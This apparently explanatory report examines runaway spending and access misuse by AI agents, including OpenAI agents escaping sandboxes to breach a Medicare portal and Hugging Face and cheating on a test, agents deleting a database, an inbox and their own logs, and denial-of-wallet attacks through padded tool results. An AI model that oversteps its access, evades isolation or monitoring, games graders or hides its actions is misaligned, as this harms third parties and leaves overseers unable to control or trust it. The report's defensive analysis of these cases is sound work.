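InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account and blocking large servers there. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed," and a better agent might well have chosen a smaller server. But the block seems safer because it works regardless of the agent's judgment.

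### A bill from stolen keys

InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside a three-person agency's $14,000 bill for a single day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. It had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models, and left permanent access keys on a server. Attackers copied the keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models.

Thieves ran up this bill, not one of the agency's own agents, but the same kind of access made both bills possible. The agency expected its chatbot to use Haiku, a cheap model, and to cost less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the switch for enabling individual models, so the thieves could use every model on offer. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the incident, recommends restrictions that would have limited the damage whether a thief or a confused agent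 was using the keys.

An operator can stop a runaway agent's spending by switching the agent off, as happened on DN42, but switching off the chatbot would not have stopped the thieves, because they had their own copy of the keys.

In both cases the owner learned of the problem from the charge itself, partly because AWS billing data can lag about a day behind use. InfoQ suggests setting up anomaly detection, an automatic alert for unusual spending, specifically for Bedrock. When InfoQ published that advice in July, the alert would have missed this bill, because AWS (2026) did not extend the service to Claude and other outside companies' models on Bedrock until August 19. Earlier AWS documentation listed Claude as an exception and warned that detecting an anomaly could take up to 24 hours.

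### Cases from the second half of 2026

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, was out at dinner when he discovered that one of his agents had used $1,000 of tokens in a weekend. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he calls the loss "pretty annoying" for one weekend but not very large.

The agent paid from a prepaid balance. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set this balance to refill automatically. Whenever it reached zero, the system charged his card another $1,000 and the agent kept running. Without the automatic refill, the balance would have worked as a spending cap, a limit that blocks further calls once the budget is gone.

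Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should cut customers off at a set spending limit unless they explicitly opt out. Some large providers have recently started to offer spending limits. After the DN42 incident, Google Cloud launched spend caps in July, and AWS introduced a monthly limit in September that pauses a project, at first for a limited number of customers.

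A much faster case involves an agent that reconciled anomalies in a financial company's accounting ledger. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes it to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record without stopping or asking for help. It made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

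The company is anonymous and Churchill's account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the DN42 case. The numbers are also surprising, since they work out to more than four calls a second at an average of $3.33 each. An agent that waits for each answer before making its next call would struggle to work that fast, so many calls probably ran in parallel. If these were ordinary model calls at the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each would have used about 670,000 input tokens. That is possible with some models, but the bill may well include other paid services.

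The largest figure for a single agent, $78,000, is also the least certain. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) reports that on July 10 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check a user interface design. The agent started 826 child tasks from this one request. It extended the work to servers, login systems, auditing and software release, and switched to a newer model without permission. There were no spending caps or alerts, and the agent deleted most of its logs.

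Cross puts the cost at $78,000, or about $94 per task. This is an estimate based on the tokens used, so it may not match what anybody paid, and the missing logs make it hard to check. The article appeared in a small outlet, and there seems to be no public first-hand account. If the report is accurate, the cost grew because the agent ran many tasks, none of them especially expensive, so a limit on the number of tasks would have stopped it, but a limit on the cost of each task might not have.

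Amazon itself had a far bigger overrun, although it may not have involved an agent. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which cites a Financial Times report, Amazon used Claude to match author records with products in its store. The job cost $1.8 million, ran 860 percent over budget and failed. Nobody noticed the overspending for five months. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples don't reflect how its teams work.

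The timing of monthly invoices, which The Next Web blames for the delay, can't be the whole explanation, because at least four would have arrived in five months. A more likely reason is that $1.8 million is easy to overlook at a company with more than $180 billion in quarterly revenue. The agency with the stolen keys could hardly have overlooked $14,000, because it normally paid about a thousandth of that.

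Dividing each cost by the time it took somebody to notice gives a rough hourly rate:

| Case | Reported cost | Time until somebody noticed | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxio's agent | $1,000 | A weekend | $21 |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | About 24 hours | $272 |
| Amazon's matching job | $1.8 million | Five months | About $490 |
| Stolen keys | $14,000 | A day | $583 |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Over $50,000 |

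These averages hide any bursts of spending, but the differences are large enough to matter. Someone checking up-to-date spending figures every hour could have stopped the Amazon job after about $490. In the accounting case, an hourly check might have come too late to save any money, and only an automatic limit would have been fast enough. The Amazon job became so expensive because it ran for so long, not because it spent money especially fast.

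### The $47,000 loop

The most often repeated story about runaway agents is harder to assess. In it, four agents were helping users research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two kept exchanging messages for 11 days, running up a bill of $47,000.

*The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the story. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it to a Medium blog post. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, which was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is promotional. Only retellings now circulate, without a copy of the original post.

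The weekly costs in these retellings don't add up to the reported $47,000. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658, and none of the retellings explains the other $21,342. Even if the loop caused all the spending in those four weeks, it cost only a little over half of the reported amount.

Later versions have also added details. Anhaia notes that the original refers only to "four LangChain agents" and that a news site's retelling assigned them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Data Party THU republished a first-person summary in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, and readers could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

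None of this proves that the loop didn't happen. Two agents could plausibly get stuck asking each other for clarification, and Baeke caps his agents' message chains at five to prevent this. But the $47,000 figure is too poorly supported to count as a measured loss.

### A catalogue of overruns

Some people who lose money to an agent file a bug report. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects such reports from GitHub, where developers of open-source software discuss faults and request features. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed overruns in real use.

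Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. A project qualified if it offered some kind of cost limit or had a report with a cost overrun in its title. Khan then searched the reports for terms such as "infinite loop," "runaway" and "token limit." In the first round, a language model narrowed about 950 results by relevance before Khan read the rest and kept 76. In the second, Khan searched by hand and kept 33. An entry had to state a loss or an unusual growth in tokens, describe a specific cause, or include a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. (Maintainers are the people who run an open-source project.)

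Khan places the two rounds in the summer and autumn of 2025 and says a few entries came later, yet 15 of the 110 are from 2026. This small discrepancy doesn't undermine the individual reports, but it makes the search harder to reconstruct.

Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are cases in which a maintainer acknowledged that a cost control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline cases. The catalogue counts an overrun as confirmed if a user reported it with reproducible symptoms and the entry quotes the report, without requiring anyone to check an invoice.

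To test the coding, a second person labelled the entries without seeing the original labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89 percent. Three of the ratings were left over from entries that Khan had renumbered. Chance alone would have produced about 35 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.837, which is high. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

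However, this score applies to a different set of labels from the 63 confirmed overruns. The raters sorted entries into 27 fixed bugs, 55 unfixed bugs, 21 feature requests and seven explanations by maintainers. Khan's own coarser grouping into 63 overruns, 28 gaps, 14 requests and five borderline cases has no agreement score. The raters' labels make 82 entries bugs, so Khan must have left at least 19 bugs out of the confirmed overruns. Khan also says the line between an overrun and a feature request is the weakest part of the coding. A user who asks "Can we control X?" may be suggesting an improvement or may have just lost money, so the number 63 is best read as approximate.

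### How the overruns happened

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that never reach the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

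In a retry loop, an agent repeats a step that isn't working. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, but nothing stops the agent from trying again. Two entries about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describe a similar loop, in which the program kept compacting its own transcript. One user spent $235 in four days. Anthropic fixed that fault two days after the report, but the second entry's history refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

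Poor cost visibility means that the user can't see, or can't trust, the figure for what an agent has spent. For example, several reports about the Pydantic AI framework describe providers leaving token counts out of their replies. A program that adds up those counts will show too low a total, and a limit based on that total will take effect too late. Poor visibility makes spending harder to notice in time, so it is especially relevant to an agent with no user present. Unlike the other mechanisms, it doesn't cause any spending itself.

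The quadratic formula for long sessions reflects context growth. The most extreme example comes from Mastra, a framework for building agents. It uses a second model to observe what the main agent does, and during runs with many tool calls that observer could read up to two million tokens in a single call. At $5 per million tokens, one such call would cost $10, making the observer the expensive part of the system.

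The maintainers of another framework, smolagents, decided against having the software cut old material because it "would introduce silent errors." Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which deleting the history broke most tasks, suggest that this concern was reasonable. Cutting the history reduces the risk of a large bill, but the agent may then carry on with missing information.

Stored data can have a similar effect over a longer period. Suppose the design studio's agent saved the full text of every email thread in its notes and loaded all its notes each time it ran. Every new client would then make every future run more expensive, including heartbeats when there is nothing to do.

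The easiest cause to understand is a missing budget feature. Developers who couldn't set a limit in dollars sometimes limited the number of steps instead. This stops an endless loop, but twenty steps with a huge context can cost much more than twenty with a short one. Khan's own tests of budget software compare such limits.

An agent that delegates work can overspend even when its budget check looks correct. Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts three others at the same moment. Each one checks the budget, sees $10 and spends $8, for a total of $24. To prevent this, the software has to set aside each agent's share before the next one checks. Failures of this kind occurred in 11 entries.

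The last two mechanisms are narrower, with six entries each. In the first, the framework dropped a setting that the developer had chosen, so the provider never received it. With no error message, the developer believes the setting is in force. The second involves images and other media. Software often stores an image as a long string of letters and digits. If the framework sends that string to a model as ordinary text, the model processes all of it. In one report, a single image overflowed the context 31 times over.

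The two raters often disagreed about which mechanism applied (kappa 0.44), although they agreed more on cost visibility (0.78) and media (0.65). This is probably partly because the mechanisms overlap. A retry loop usually makes the context grow, and it lasts longer if the software has no budget and nobody can see the cost. Khan uses the same LangGraph entry as an example of both a retry loop and a missing budget, and the DN42 case would be just as hard to classify. The table is useful as a list of things that go wrong, but the difference between 13 entries and 11 means very little.

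The catalogue also has limited coverage of always-on agents. About 30 percent of its entries come from the LangChain family of frameworks, most of the rest come from other frameworks and coding tools, and only one comes from OpenClaw. The faults can occur in any agent built with this software, so the mechanisms should carry over to agents in the cloud. The amounts billed may differ, because a developer at a keyboard can stop a loop that would run all night in an unattended agent.

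### Why the reported losses are so different

The largest loss in Khan's catalogue, reported by one user of the workplace search tool Danswer, is about $2,150 and makes up most of the catalogue's total. The DN42 charge was three times that amount, the accounting agent's was about 23 times, and the $78,000 estimate for Codex is about 36 times.

The main reason is how each case became public. A journalist is more likely to write about a $50,000 bill than a $50 one. People report faults on GitHub to get them fixed, so small losses turn up there too. A developer testing an agent will often notice a loss early. A large company with a large bill may prefer to contact its provider privately. Khan's method also excludes commercial products whose code isn't public.

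The sources also cover different kinds of cost. Khan collected reports about the cost of using models, whereas most of the DN42 charge was for cloud services that the agent rented, which can cost a lot even if the agent uses few tokens. Many of Khan's entries give no amount, so the largest documented loss may not be the largest loss. News reports also usually give the initial bill. After the reduction, the DN42 operator owed $1,894, which is less than the Danswer user lost.

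Neither source, therefore, shows how large a typical runaway bill is. The press reports show that an agent with broad access can spend tens of thousands of dollars, if the less certain cases are accurate. Khan's reports are better evidence that ordinary faults in widely used software repeatedly cause smaller losses.

### How often it happens

Case reports can't show how common runaway bills are, because nobody knows how many agents ran without one. Sixty-three overruns would be a high rate among 1,000 agents but a very low one among ten million. Khan makes no claim about frequency and warns that the search deliberately looked for projects with cost problems. The entries rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then, so the risk for each agent may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

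Khan tried to reduce the problem by looking at 20 popular agent projects without first checking them for cost problems. Of 3,461 reports, Khan read 186 in full and found 63 that seemed to qualify, from 12 of the projects. The number of confirmed overruns is also 63, by coincidence. Only one person coded the reports, and the evidence for most was a title and a first comment. The exercise suggests that cost problems are widespread among popular projects, but it doesn't show what share of agents or users is affected.

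Loops stopped before they cost much are even harder to count. Khan found no case in the catalogue in which a project prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. But when a limit stops a loop after 20 calls, the user usually has no reason to file a report, so a catalogue of complaints would contain few such cases even if they were common.

If only expensive cases become public, the average loss can look much higher than it is. Imagine 1,000 loops, of which a limit stops 990 at a cost of $2.40 each, while the other ten run all weekend and cost $18,900 each. If only those ten were reported, the average reported loss would be $18,900, but the average over all the loops would be about $191. Reports can also understate losses, since companies have good reasons to keep their worst bills quiet.

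Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines the team's archive of 3,808 coding sessions, including uneventful ones. In 52 of them, the team had used a mode in which Codex keeps working towards a goal. Those 52 sessions consumed half of all the input tokens, and on average each used 72 times as many as an ordinary session. Much of this usage came while Codex was waiting for something else to finish. The software restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and each time the model read a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens to check whether anything had changed.

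The proportion comes from a single team that investigated because it was using up its weekly allowance in a day, so other teams' proportions may be quite different. Codex was also working on particular goals and wasn't an always-on agent. But an agent that stays in service indefinitely spends most of its time waiting, and whether it sleeps or keeps checking during that time could affect its bill more than the work it does. Because the team had a weekly allowance and no card on file to pay for more, it ran out of Codex for the week instead of running up a bill.

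## Case reports of unattended agents misusing access

A weekly allowance can stop an agent from spending, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads, changes or deletes before then. Two of the most serious known cases of agents misusing access come from OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026. Neither involved an always-on agent or a customer, but the agents worked for long stretches without anybody following each step, as the design studio's agent does at 2:10 a.m.

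### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an agent look into public spending on medicine, and it broke into a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Canberra time.

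Nobody had given the agent an account on the portal, but it had access to the open internet and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The portal holds non-sensitive information, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), so the direct damage seems to have been small.

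The delay was much worse. The table follows the news from the agent to the public.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody there seeing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From then until the prime minister's office heard | About 8 days |
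| From then until the public heard | About 5 days |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It then wrote to an address for tips from the public, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day.

Only the first row is detection delay in the usual sense. But Services Australia couldn't fix the portal until it knew about the flaw, and by then 84 days had passed. An owner harmed by her own agent can act as soon as she notices, but a stranger may also have to wait for the owner to get in touch.

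Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15 and had already begun to strengthen the system. On September 28, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government "websites," in the plural. A headline by Hollingworth (2026), *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, refers to three other government systems as potentially compromised, so the breach may extend beyond the portal.

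### The Hugging Face intrusion

A month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them in cloud sandboxes and didn't intend them to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents got around the isolation, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

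*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that independent investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

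The only customer-facing data affected at Hugging Face was in five datasets containing solutions to the test and a related test, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note on the message board to May 12. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. By July 11, they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

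OpenAI therefore noticed eight days after its agents reached those servers and almost ten weeks after the first note. Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert.

Much of the effort could not have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

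Some agents refused to take part, and one paused after objecting that nobody had authorised work on a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A rule requiring agents to wait for approval is weak if they can't tell who is entitled to give it.

OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack, delayed some of its training and tightened the isolation of its sandboxes. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, to more of its internal work. Severe alerts now page a person, who is expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

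OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had already studied this incident closely and used it to improve its monitors, and the next incident may look different.

### A deleted database and a 13-hour outage

The OpenAI agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. In other cases the access was already there.

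In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, described on X how a coding agent had deleted his company's live database. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a key it had found in an unrelated file. The company had created the key to manage web addresses, but the hosting provider, Railway, also accepted it for deleting data. A single nine-second call deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume.

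PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered the newer data. Crane's first-hand account comes from an angry customer, so it may be harsher on the two suppliers than a neutral one would be. People normally use Cursor at their desks, so this was probably a coding session with someone nearby rather than an agent left running overnight. The key is still a good example of ambient authority, Goel's term for access that an agent picks up from its surroundings. A cloud agent with an old key on its disk could do the same thing.

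Amazon had an outage with a similar cause in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to track their cloud costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and the service was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It has since required a second person to review such access to live systems.

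Amazon has an interest in blaming the settings rather than its product, but both explanations can be true. The agent chose a drastic fix, and the permissions let it carry it out without anyone else's approval.

### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, couldn't stop her agent even though she was watching it.

Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and according to her posts on X, it filled the context until the harness compacted the older messages into a summary that left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting email and continued while she sent repeated messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to her Mac mini to end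 the program.

This happened on a personal machine while the owner was following along from another device, so she noticed the problem very quickly. Most of the damage happened while she was getting to the computer. The agent later saved her rule in its persistent memory, where the next summary wouldn't erase it. That is an improvement, but if the mail software itself had required her confirmation, losing the rule would have done no harm.

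An always-on agent in the cloud would compact its context in the same way, but its owner couldn't run to the computer. She would need another way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent reading her messages.

### The stolen Drift tokens

An agent's access can be misused even when the agent does nothing wrong. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift belonged to the sales software company Salesloft, and many companies that used it had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The tokens gave Drift standing access to those records, so anyone who stole them could use the same access.

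Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18, and that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that could get them into other systems. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which ended the thefts but also disconnected the product for legitimate users. Customers then had to replace any credentials stored in their records.

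Investigators later traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account, which the attackers had entered as early as March. The victims had little chance of noticing the attack because, from inside Salesforce, an attacker using Drift's stolen token looks much like Drift.

### Three causes

These cases have three causes, and most involve more than one. An agent may go beyond its task, its permissions may be broader than the task requires, or an outsider may use its access.

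| Case | Agent exceeded its task | Permissions too broad | Outsider used the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | No |
| PocketOS database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon outage | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Yue's inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drift tokens | No | Partly | Yes |

The "partly" answers involve some difficult judgments. The Medicare agent needed internet access for its research, but probably not unrestricted access. OpenAI intended the agents in the security test to have very little access, but it had also removed safeguards that might have restrained them. Drift needed customer records to work, but a chatbot rarely has a reason to export them in bulk.

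Misuse by an agent and misuse by thieves who steal its credentials need different remedies. A key that could only manage web addresses would have saved PocketOS's database, however badly the agent behaved. In the Drift case, thieves misused the access, so better behaviour by Drift would not have helped. Short-lived tokens would have helped, provided the thieves couldn't renew them.

Narrow permissions would help in more of these cases than any other remedy, but the two OpenAI cases show that they only restrain an agent that can't get around them. Removing secrets was enough in Goel's experiment, but that agent wasn't searching for unknown flaws in other companies' software. A more capable and persistent agent may try to get around a refusal. OpenAI found that the same model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when it ran with the harness and instructions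 of the public ChatGPT. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, whose agents normally run with such protections, though the figure comes from OpenAI's own measurements.

### Could a present user have stopped it?

It is tempting to blame all this on the missing user. But in several of these cases there was a person around.

The Medicare breach happened in the middle of the night in Canberra, which was between about 11 a.m. and noon on a Thursday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Plenty of people were presumably at work there, but none of them was reading that agent's steps, because the company runs far too many agents for anyone to read all their steps. Someone who had been reading might well have stopped the agent after its failed attempts on the first institute, before it reached the portal.

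OpenAI's staff had three chances to prevent the intrusion that harmed Hugging Face, but they didn't understand what they were seeing. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the people on call traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. They decided that the test didn't need to stop. The team that had seen similar behaviour in May evidently hadn't made its significance clear to those handling the July outage either.

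Hugging Face had to reconstruct 17,600 actions, and according to Constellation Research, the successful ones were hidden among thousands of failures. Even an attentive person would have struggled to review that many, since reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 49 hours.

At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to notice and interrupt it. A person could have prevented it only by reviewing the command beforehand and realising that the volume held live data. The same is probably true of the Amazon outage, where a second reviewer might have objected to deleting the environment. Yue noticed in time to save part of her inbox, but only because she could reach the machine. Drift's users could not have seen the thefts by watching the chatbot, because the thieves weren't using it.

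The absence of a user is therefore a poor explanation for why these failures began, though it better explains why some of them lasted so long, particularly the Medicare breach. Even there, the missing safeguard was a person or program that checked the agent's actions and could recognise a bad one. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold, whom Coker quotes, concludes that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories couldn't see its agent probing a stranger's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they have dedicated monitoring.

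Watching an agent all night would have prevented fewer of these failures than its owner might expect. She would gain more from requiring confirmation for deletion commands and removing old keys.

### Who has to tell

All six cases are public because a victim, a journalist or someone else published them. Crane and Yue posted on social media. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a long technical account of that incident within about five weeks of admitting its involvement, but it took at least 29 days to email Services Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

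Publicity about one case can also bring out others. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during testing. Without that attack, the companies might have taken longer to look for such cases or mention them.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was writing its own framework for reporting such incidents, and that some safety researchers had criticised the idea of a voluntary one. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, similarly complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening." European rules may also not cover the model that OpenAI blames, which the company never released, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

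In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and standards that would require rapid notification of incidents, with financial penalties still to be set (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's review of the Medicare breach, examines AI companies' reporting obligations and how government agencies share information.

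The standards would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. A small business whose agent accessed someone else's database without permission would apparently not have to report it, and might not have noticed the access.

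## Controlled experiments on resource exhaustion and spending limits

Nobody knows what the DN42 agent would have spent if the network's members hadn't interfered, because it ran only once and the bill includes whatever they added. Researchers can measure how much an attacker adds by giving the same agent the same task with and without one. They can also test whether a spending limit works, which is hard to learn from bug reports because few people report charges that a limit prevented.

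### Denial of wallet

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it stops responding. In serverless computing, the cloud provider runs a customer's code whenever a request comes in, adds capacity as needed and charges for each use, so a flooded site may stay up while its owner's bill climbs. Zhang and colleagues credit Kelly and colleagues with formally defining this attack, called denial of wallet, as forced financial exhaustion in services that charge by use.

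Agents make the attack easier. Someone attacking a serverless site has to keep sending requests, but an agent re-sends old tool results by itself, so one long result is enough. If the studio's agent looks up exchange rates through an outside service, someone who takes control of that service could return the correct rate followed by several pages of filler. The invoice would be right, but the studio would pay for the filler again at every step. The attacker wouldn't need anyone's key, unlike the thieves who ran up $14,000 on the agency's account.

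### How far an attacker can drive up consumption

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a broad test of such attacks. They gave agents a task and a search tool whose results the researchers controlled, and let the model decide whether to use the tool. They tried six kinds of attack. Some returned a lot of text from the start, some began with short results that grew longer, and one was meant to make the model write long answers. Nothing carried over from one session to the next.

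A small side experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. An agent had to find some facts in a three-page document. When the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, each of the next three calls read about 400 tokens more than in a harmless session. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214, as the cost formula for long sessions predicts. When the harness removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared. The agent found the right answer in all eight sessions, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect anything. (The researchers left out the token counts of two sessions because of unexplained jumps.)

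The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six families of models, including GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B, all old by late-2026 standards. In the most extreme session, the agent read 14,293 times as many tokens as in its first call. But the most expensive attacked session cost only $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. The median attacked session cost about $0.72.

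The ratio looks much worse than the bill because it divides the tokens read in the whole session by those read in the first call. Harmless sessions also have high ratios. In five of the six model families, the median harmless session read between 24 and 55 times as much as its first call, and one harmless GPT-4o session reached 209. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000-token tool results, after 20 calls an agent has read 96 times as much as in its first call, and after 200 calls 8,160 times as much. Even without an attacker, its ratio would pass 14,293 after about 265 calls.

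The ratio also depends on how short the first call is. The sessions in this experiment averaged only about six calls. Even in a session of 20 calls, each tool result would have to be about 75 times as long as the starting prompt to produce a ratio of 14,293. That can happen in a test with a very short prompt. An always-on agent loads instructions, notes and tool descriptions before it starts, so the same attack would produce a much smaller ratio, though the bill might be higher.

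The 14,293 and the $3.40 may not come from the same session. The dollar figures cover only the 69 attacked sessions that used a model with a listed price. They also exclude discounts for cached text, so the actual bills may have been lower.

The median attacked session cost about 50 times as much as the median harmless one, but the harmless sessions involved a different task, which accounts for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which attacked and harmless agents completed the same four-step task. In that comparison, the attacks raised the average cost by at most 31 percent, and one lowered it slightly.

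However, fixing the number of steps prevents the attacker from making the session longer, which is the most effective method of attack. Across the main experiment, the sessions with the most calls tended to have the highest ratios. The bluntest attack on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two calls in all nine trials, and those agents read on average only 23 times as much as in their first call. An attack that began with short results and lengthened them later kept the same model running for longer and reached an average of 386 times. The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on when the agent stops, which varied a lot even between repeated trials of the same attack.

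### What an agent that never ends would add

The researchers limited the number of calls and the budget in their live experiments, so an attacked session could cost more than the $3.40 maximum they recorded. An always-on agent might also consult the same compromised service repeatedly. If it did so on each of 48 heartbeats a day, at the median cost of an attacked session, the attack would cost $34 a day, or about $1,030 a month. At the $3.40 maximum, it would cost about $4,900 a month.

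Padding left in a session can also keep adding to costs after the attack stops. Suppose all heartbeats share one session and a single bad result adds 10,000 tokens to it. The agent then reads an extra 480,000 tokens a day, which costs $2.40 at the illustrative price of $5 per million, until the harness shortens the transcript. If the agent copies the padding into its persistent memory, even a fresh session may load it. These effects are calculated rather than measured, because Zhang and colleagues started every session clean.

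Starting a fresh session for each event, which already saves money in ordinary use, would therefore also limit the damage from a bad tool result. It wouldn't help if the agent went back to the same service every time.

### Why other experiments give such different ratios

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack can raise the cost of a query up to 658 times, counting only output tokens, the text that the model writes. In the experiment, Mistral Large normally wrote 87 tokens per query. The average rose to 57,255 when a malicious tool server made the model complete a long, pointless procedure before giving it the information it needed. At an illustrative $25 per million output tokens, the cost of a query would rise from about a fifth of a cent to $1.43.

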